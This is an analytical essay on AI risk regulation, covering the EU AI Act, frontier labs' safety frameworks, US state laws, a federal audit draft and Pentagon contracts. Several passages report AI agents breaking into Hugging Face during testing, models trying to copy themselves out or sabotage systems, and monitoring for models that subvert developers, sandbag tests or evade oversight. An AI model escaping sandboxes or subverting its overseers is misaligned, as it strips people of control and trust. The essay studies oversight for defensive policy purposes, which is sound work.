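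The Act ranks risk-reduction measures in almost the same order as ISO 14971. Design comes first, as far as technically feasible, then controls, then information and, where appropriate, training. For the ambulance program, designing the software never to rank a call low when the caller mentions chest pain would take priority over a notice reminding dispatchers to listen for it.

The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment or set a threshold, so in practice the provider decides first and an authority may disagree later.

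Providers must test the system before they sell it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. If the ambulance company set a target of putting 98 per cent of cardiac arrests in the top group and its program reached only 96, it could not then lower the target to 95. But the company chooses the target itself, and the article requires only that the target suit the system's intended purpose. The company must also consider whether its program is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, who may describe their symptoms less clearly.

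Companies that already manage risk under another EU law can combine that process with the one the AI Act requires. The maker of the X-ray tool could add the Act's requirements to its existing risk file instead of starting a second one.

### Faults and attacks in Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle, and requires the instructions for use to state accuracy figures. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while cybersecurity means resilience to unauthorised third parties trying to change how the system behaves. A siren in the background that drowns out the caller is a robustness problem. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal lists attacks that include poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks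 on confidentiality.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that attacks and unintentional causes can both affect the model, its training data or the inputs it receives in use, so an engineer may not know at first which paragraph of Article 15 applies.

Neither paragraph clearly covers misuse by an authorised user, or an agent that exceeds its task unless a court reads "error" broadly enough to include it. Article 9 covers both cases better because it starts from the risk to people. According to the aai-institute guide *Risk Management System*, Article 9 also requires an assessment of use by a malicious actor. However, the article refers only to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers pranks more clearly than misuse by a foreign intelligence service.

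Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, may count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Article 9 would still require the provider to analyse what a successful attack could do to a patient.

### Monitoring and changes after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a written plan. The provider then uses this analysis in the third step of the risk management process in Article 9. The Commission was supposed to issue a compulsory template for the plan, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The EU made this change so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisations, but it will also be harder for an authority to compare plans that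 differ in format.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the amended Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they generally have up to 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check before sale. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If the ambulance company let its program cancel calls as well as rank them, the purpose would clearly have changed. If the company only replaced the language model inside, it might argue that the new model is better and that compliance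 is unaffected, but it could not know this without repeating much of its analysis. The duty to keep the Article 9 process up to date applies whether or not the modification is substantial.

For systems that continue to learn after the sale, the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider has determined and documented in advance. This resembles the predetermined plans for American medical devices, except that the FDA reviews those plans, whereas the ambulance company would write and approve its own.

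The Act goes further than the American device rules in regulating the company behind the model. Under Article 25, a provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate and disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly stated that the system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The Omnibus spelled out this second duty and made breaches of either duty subject to fines.

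A written agreement could require a developer to warn the ambulance company before changing the model. The depot's contractor received no such warning about blank inspection fields. The Act leaves the details of the agreement to the two companies, and a small provider may have little bargaining power with a large developer.

### Who assesses the system and what authorities can see

Before the sale, the provider of the ambulance program checks its own work. The same is true of most uses on the Act's high-risk list:

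| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch, hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems on the list, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| The same biometric systems without full use of such standards | An outside body |
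| Regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the three parts of a self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to read the analysis before an ambulance service starts using the system.

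The outside bodies, called notified bodies, are testing and certification organisations that national authorities have approved. Under *Annex VII* of the Act, they examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, and carry out periodic audits. They can see the training data, and they can demand more tests or run their own. They can also access the trained model, but only after other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient.

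The provider must keep the technical documentation, which describes the risk management system, for ten years, and automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. National authorities can demand both. They can also access training data and, if documents and tests prove insufficient, source code.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than the national authority, supervises a system when the same company or group of companies built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure. If OpenAI sold its own ambulance program, the AI Office would supervise it, but a small company that built one on OpenAI's model would answer to its national authority. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, and require it to preserve data. To compel cooperation, the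 Office can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

Most breaches of the high-risk duties carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Supplying false or misleading information carries a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. In each case, the higher figure is the limit for most companies.

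### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 9 depends on a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. For these models, the Act's rules address systemic risk, meaning harm from the most capable models that could spread across society. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

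Article 55 is short, so most of the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter calls for each company to write a framework for managing systemic risk and apply it to every model in this class.

The company must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also run a structured search for other risks and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. This is closer to hazard analysis than to a list of tests, though the Code does not name a method such as STPA.

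To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what the model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities. The company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail, and it can release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Because the company chooses the tiers, it still decides which risks are acceptable, but the Code makes that decision more visible.

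The company records its reasoning in a model report and sends it to the AI Office by the time of release, or in some cases shortly afterwards. It must update the report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a change in the model's abilities. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. This schedule helps because the company might otherwise fail to notice a reason to reopen its analysis.

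The Code requires companies to have independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it has searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could weaken the rule if companies offer too little time or access for anyone to accept the work.

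Separate commitments cover safety and security measures. Safety measures change what the model does for its users, for example by filtering dangerous training data, monitoring requests or releasing the model in stages. Security measures protect the model from theft and unauthorised access, and the company must state which attackers it is defending against. The two overlap because the section on insider threats covers models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems or sabotage them. OpenAI's runaway agents would therefore be a problem for the security team, even though no outsider had attacked the company.

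The signatories published by the Commission in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show how it meets its duties, but the Omnibus states that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so the Commission may still find that the company has failed to meet them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission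 has had these powers for only two months, which is too short to judge how strictly it will use them.

### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus moved both dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, less than a week before the first original deadline.

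| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models sold before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emergency dispatch |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

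The last date matters because the Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. If the ambulance company sold its first copy in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design to private ambulance services indefinitely without complying with Article 9. For public services, it would have to comply by August 2030. The company would also have a reason to avoid improvements, since a significant change would subject it to the full set of duties.

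The EU justified the delay mainly by citing the lack of technical standards and of national authorities to supervise the rules. Following a standard is optional, but a provider that follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the ambulance company would have to work out what makes a risk management system adequate, and 27 national authorities might each judge that differently.

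The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities that a provider uses to make sure it follows the Act. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes it as part of a broader suite for all sectors. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists 12 July 2026 as the date of its adoption and 14 October as the date it applies through a Commission decision.

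The risk management standard, which the same bodies have been drafting as prEN 18228, is more important for Article 9, but it had not been published when they announced EN 18286 as the first standard. A company therefore has a recognised standard for organising its safety work, but not yet one for deciding which risks to look for or when to stop reducing them.

### Disputes over acceptable risk, self-assessment and cost

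Before the Act became law, critics objected to how it treated acceptable risk. The Commission's original proposal required "any" residual risk to be judged acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called this unworkable and backed European Parliament amendments that would have added reasonableness, a cost-benefit comparison, and more involvement of the people affected. The final text refers to "relevant" residual risk and leaves out risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce, but it still contains no explicit cost-benefit test.

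*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* suggests filling the gap with existing legal principles, including proportionality and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under ALARP, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose that hiring a second dispatcher to review low-ranked calls costs €200,000 a year and prevents one death every two years. The cost is €400,000 per death prevented, which few people would call grossly excessive. If the review prevented one death in 100 years, the cost would be €20 million per death, and the company could reasonably decline to hire the dispatcher.

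This is a workable answer for deaths and injuries if someone can estimate them. It helps less with fundamental rights. If callers with foreign accents wait 40 seconds longer on average, the company has no way to convert that delay into an amount it should spend to remove it. The principle also doesn't settle who makes the calculation.

Self-assessment raises the conflict of interest that contributed to the Nimrod and 737 MAX disasters. The Act's preamble defends self-assessment as a first stage, because the bodies that certify products have little experience with the different risks of AI in other fields. The Omnibus supports this argument, since it cites delays in setting up national conformity assessment systems as one reason for the postponement. Requiring outside approval for every hiring or dispatch program in 2027 might have produced a long queue or many careless certificates.

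Authorities can also inspect the company's records after the sale and fine the company if they find its analysis inadequate. This helps only if they inspect the records before people are hurt. One compromise would be to require outside assessment for the few listed uses in which a mistake can kill quickly, including emergency dispatch, and let providers assess the rest themselves for now.

Small companies complain about the cost, and the EU has accepted much of this criticism. The Omnibus extends simplified quality management from the very smallest companies to most small and medium-sized ones. These companies and somewhat larger firms are also due to get a shorter form for technical documentation. Their maximum fine is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, instead of the higher. A firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000 for most breaches, instead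 of €15 million.

Under the Omnibus, simpler paperwork must not reduce the level of protection. This condition is essential because a company with 20 employees could supply the dispatch program for a whole country. The length of its risk analysis should therefore depend on the number of callers, not the size of its staff.

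## Frontier developers' safety frameworks and the American laws that cover them

American frontier developers must follow the European rules when they sell in Europe. In the United States, they wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and several states have since turned parts of those frameworks into legal duties. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying the most capable models at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first framework that September, and METR later counted twelve frameworks.

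These duties apply to the company that trains the model. The contractor that adapts a model for the depot does not have to write a framework, so the laws would help it only indirectly, by making its supplier more careful or more open.

### How a framework works

A safety framework names a few dangers, sets a level of capability at which each becomes serious, describes tests for that level and ties safeguards to it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

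OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company that built the model therefore also accepts the residual risk, which only a government official can do under the American military standard.

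Thresholds can still affect what developers do. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It began requiring its strictest security for all work on the models and paused a significant number of training and evaluation jobs until it could move those jobs to safer systems.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels, and the company runs tests that should warn it before a model reaches one. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also began as a set of thresholds with safeguards attached, but the company rewrote it in February 2026.

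### Thresholds compared with hazard analysis

A threshold is set for what a model can do, while a hazard analysis examines how the whole deployed system could cause a loss. Suppose the developer of the depot's model tests it for all three dangers in OpenAI's framework and finds it well below the High threshold. That result is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model reads a blank inspection field as "no defects found". The depot's contractor could find that fault through a hazard analysis, but would have no reason to check whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent. A government that wanted protection against both dangers would need both the developer's capability tests and the contractor's hazard analysis.

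The difference also matters for dangers that the frameworks do name. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff's early use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The company takes this as evidence for releasing models gradually. It is also evidence that a list of capabilities is a poor guide to what a persistent agent will do with real accounts and obstacles. A hazard analysis might not have predicted the same failures, but it would at least have required analysts to ask what the agent could reach.

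Testing a capability can itself be hazardous. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software when they broke into Hugging Face.

Thresholds have one advantage over a hazard record, because they commit a company in advance to act when a test gives a particular result, while even a long list of hazards does not specify when to stop. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* accordingly recommends using its method alongside thresholds and model evaluations. The analysis would show which dangers need a threshold and which safeguards depend on each other.

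That paper found that the frameworks rely on workshops and expert discussion, with no systematic method, and this is still largely true. A few weeks after it appeared, Google DeepMind revised its framework and promised to identify risks systematically. That is a better aim, but the company did not commit to a procedure such as STPA. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can follow such a standard and still look for hazards by holding a workshop. Developers may do more than they publish, but outsiders can't assess unpublished work.

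### Anthropic's risk reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another and how much risk remains. A Risk Report is closer to a hazard analysis than test scores are, because its writers have to connect dangers to the measures against them, and readers can check that reasoning for gaps.

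Under the same revision, Anthropic explains its risks more fully but promises less about what it will do if they are too high. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that it had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Because a law would also bind those competitors, it could require such reports and attach consequences to them.

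### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its main framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds.

A more specific proposal followed on 28 September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

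The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical evidence under three headings:

| What the case should show | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|
| Training does not teach the model to misbehave | People and AI agents review the training tasks. Graders penalise attempts to cheat, and they cannot see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so it has no incentive to disguise it. Staff track whether the model recognises tests, and block the run past a set limit. |
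| The model cannot get out | Versions of the model from the actual training run attack the sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, and every service it can reach. |
| Someone will notice and react | Monitors watch the agents live. The company stores transcripts where nobody can alter them. A serious alert reaches a person on call and can pause the run automatically. |

Under the proposal, several senior people would review each safety case, and each could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The reviewers would include the head of the research team or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time,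 the run would stop.

Mylius used STPA to identify a scenario in which a security team could not overrule research managers who wanted to finish a task. The veto would address that weakness. Automatic pausing would also help, because the research could no longer continue during a delay. The company would also have to trace where it had used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models. This resembles the duty to trace a faulty aircraft part through the fleet.

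The guidelines include pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why. This gives dissenters a recognised moment to object, but it is still a kind of workshop, so participants could miss the same connection everyone else missed. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, supports the guidelines but worries about their reliance on enumerating risks. He also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Aviation authorities treat near misses similarly, and a company that records only successful escapes will have very little data before a serious one occurs.

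The guidelines cover training but not deployment, inside the company or outside it. A safety case under them could show that the depot's model had never escaped its sandbox, but it would not cover the supervisor's screen. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds limits in current safety cases for frontier AI by comparing them with established practice in safety assurance. Mylius cites a 2025 argument by Ryan Greenblatt, whose team later investigated the Hugging Face incident. Greenblatt argued that AI companies are unlikely to make safety cases that give high assurance, because it is so difficult to secure their systems well enough and to rule out models that scheme. If he is right, requiring a convincing case before every training run would either stop frontier training or lower the standard for a convincing case.

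OpenAI had put some of this into practice by November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. The decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so review of any particular decision is not guaranteed. OpenAI can change the process whenever it likes until a law or contract requires the review.

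### What California, New York and Illinois require

The first of the state laws was California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026, as the news site TensorFeed notes. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

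These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and test thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduce that risk, protect their models' weights and handle incidents, and whether they use outside assessors. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, which is far more harm than the crash of the depot's helicopter would cause.

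New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the Californian law after amendments that brought the two closer together. Its deadline for reporting an incident is shorter, 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The federal draft in the last column of this table borrows much of California's wording but adds a licensed auditor:

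| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What else they must write | A report with each new frontier model, and reports of serious incidents | Disclosures to the state, and reports of serious incidents | A report with each new model, reports of serious incidents, and a response to each audit |
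| Who checks | The state attorney general | The state attorney general and the new office | Licensed auditors, a federal centre, and federal and state attorneys general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either state law in one respect, by requiring an annual independent audit from 2028. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

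Two other Californian proposals concern auditors. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before they carry out audits required by state law, and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. It would not require developers to write anything new. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. That defence would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

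OpenAI's response to SB 53 is an early sign of what such laws achieve. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how it complies with the Californian and European rules, and said that its older framework goes beyond current legal requirements. The governance framework applies to models deployed externally and, in some cases, to models deployed internally that might get around oversight. It is unclear whether agents in a test environment, like those that attacked Hugging Face, count as deployed.

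### What an auditor can test

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, or whether the framework is good enough to find the hazards. Suppose a developer promises to test each model for cyberattack skills before release and to have its safety group read the results. An auditor checking compliance would look for the test reports, the release date and the minutes of the safety group's meeting. If all three are in order, the company passes, even if its tests leave out agents that share discoveries with one another. An auditor checking the framework itself would have to notice that omission, which requires knowledge of the model, time to run tests and permission to criticise the plan.

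QinetiQ's sign-off on the Nimrod shows that an assessor can fail at both. Even a perfect compliance audit would have caught only some of the Nimrod's problems, such as the open hazards, and might have accepted Boeing's rating of MCAS because the company had followed official guidance.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require an independent audit. Developers must describe their use of outside assessors, and the state can punish them for breaking their published promises or making false statements about risk. This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, which contain fewer promises they could break. The Illinois audit uses outside auditors, but its value will depend on whether they may judge the framework itself or only whether the company follows it.

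The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft proposed by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" every six months. The federal draft is the clearest of these texts on what an audit must cover, because the auditor would both check compliance and assess whether the framework, monitoring and mitigations are adequate.

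The auditor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose narrow security rules, but the auditor would have to report any material limit on its work. The auditor's lead partner would sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits nothing important, which would give that partner a reason to read the file. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell the government. A model update could therefore reopen the assessment before the next audit was due.

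### Gaps in the federal draft

The draft uses "adequate" in an unusual sense. Mitigation is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Its expected damage is $10 billion, so expected benefits of $11 billion would be enough, even if another $100 million of safety work could halve the risk. The ALARP principle would require that work, because it would cost far less than the $5 billion of expected damage it would prevent. The draft's test also depends on a forecast of benefits, which the developer has a strong incentive to be optimistic about.

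The auditor would assess the framework against a list of dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and models that evade control. The list covers harm from both attackers and the system's own failures, which is an advantage over the military standard, which covers only unintentional harm. But nobody would have to look for dangers that Congress left off the list.

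The penalties are also weak. The audit section fines developers that do not hire an auditor, refuse access, fail to file or keep reports, or mislead the government, but it has no fine for a developer whose framework the auditor finds inadequate. The draft would require the government to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory, but it does not say how strict they must be. Under lenient rules, a company could pay for a critical report every six months without having to fix its framework.

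Auditors would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most firms might refuse the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But victims would lose a way to punish careless auditing, so punishment would depend mostly on the government's power to revoke a licence.

The framework and audit sections would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, and companies would have up to a year to comply, which leaves time for about four or five audits of each developer. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from lawful federal government activity, so much military use could fall outside the audits regardless of how many deaths it might cause.

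The draft would override state laws that regulate the development of AI models, although state attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal rules. It is not law, and the text of 2 June 2026 is a discussion draft without a bill number. Three months later, OpenAI's head of global affairs was still calling for mandatory national requirements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that the company would keep supporting state bills until Congress acted.

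### The White House accord and outside assessors

The federal government has so far obtained only a promise that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump described as "morally binding". It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported.

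OpenAI cited the accord on 16 November when it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code and training data. He thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but gave them less access than Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September, when Altman agreed to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

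Apollo's part gives an idea of what a test of adequacy involves. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about it, the monitors would detect this.

Each claim could turn out to be false, and the assessors can look for evidence beyond what OpenAI selected. The effort totals 24 person-months on one group of hazards, six times what the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent.

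Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are better than publishing nothing, but the company being assessed still controls some of the evidence that readers will see, and it could decline to renew the arrangement.

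### Objections to fixing a method in law

Opponents of a required method argue that AI changes too fast. OpenAI expects its own guidelines to change as it learns, and a statute that named today's tests could be obsolete in a year. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against a duty to search for hazards systematically, because engineers have applied STPA to aircraft, insulin dosing and cloud services without rewriting it for each. The federal draft would instead have auditors propose their own methods, with a plan for keeping them up to date. Auditors could lose their licences if the technology made those methods obsolete. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. It could revise a method faster than a legislature could, but the companies would then be helping to write the standards used to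 judge them.

A second worry is that the analysis becomes box-ticking. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in protest, believes people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that culture matters but argues that rules and laws do too, while accepting that determined people can game any rule. The Nimrod safety case supports Robinson's view, since it was compulsory and nearly worthless. But a good culture is hard to verify from outside, and it can disappear when a company falls behind its rivals. A written analysis at least gives employees, auditors and courts something to compare with what the company did.

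Cost is a stronger objection for small firms than for the companies these laws cover. If a person-month of expert work costs $30,000, Apollo's 24 months would cost $720,000, or about 0.14 per cent of the revenue of a company just over the $500 million threshold. Delay matters more, because a developer that stops to finish its analysis may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is an argument for applying the same duty to every developer, and OpenAI has made it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes its proposal to require all developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the limit or how a company would pass.

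Companies also complain that 50 states could write 50 different laws. So far the problem is smaller, because New York moved its law closer to California's, and OpenAI uses one document to address both California's and the European Union's requirements. It could grow if states required different methods, since the same model serves customers in all of them. A single federal rule would solve this only if it were at least as demanding as the laws it replaced. The current federal draft could replace Illinois's permanent requirement for annual audits with a requirement for audits every six months that expires after three years.

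## American defence contracts for frontier AI

The federal draft on auditing frontier developers could leave out much military use, but the Department of Defense does not need a new law to set conditions on what it buys. It can require a hazard analysis by contract, as it has long done for aircraft and weapons. The duties that Congress has passed or proposed for frontier AI suppliers mostly concern theft, sabotage and incident reporting.

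### How the Pentagon buys frontier models

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract in 2025 with a ceiling of $200 million, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The companies were to provide language models, agents and cloud services. Soon afterwards, the department announced GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors.

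OpenAI's 2025 contract was an "other transaction agreement", a form of contract that Congress created partly to attract companies that avoid government work. Most of the ordinary procurement regulations do not apply to it, so the two sides negotiate the terms. If the depot's contractor had an ordinary contract, a new safety clause in those regulations could apply automatically. Under an other transaction agreement, an official would have to ask for the clause and get the company to accept it.

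In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department left out Anthropic after a dispute over limits the company wanted on surveillance and warfare.

Little of the text of these agreements is public. In February 2026, OpenAI published an extract from an earlier classified agreement, which mostly concerns permitted uses. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, within stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The extract also cites the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing before deployment. OpenAI keeps control of its own safeguards. These terms would not require anyone to analyse hazards, such as how a repair-planning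 agent could leave a cracked blade unnoticed.

### The security framework in the fiscal 2026 defence law

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security.

Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, hidden instructions in prompts, jailbreaks, data leaks and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

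Section 1513 requires the department to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. The framework covers subjects including insider threats, supply chains, tampering and theft, and the department may build on its existing cybersecurity certification. The department must then amend the defence procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

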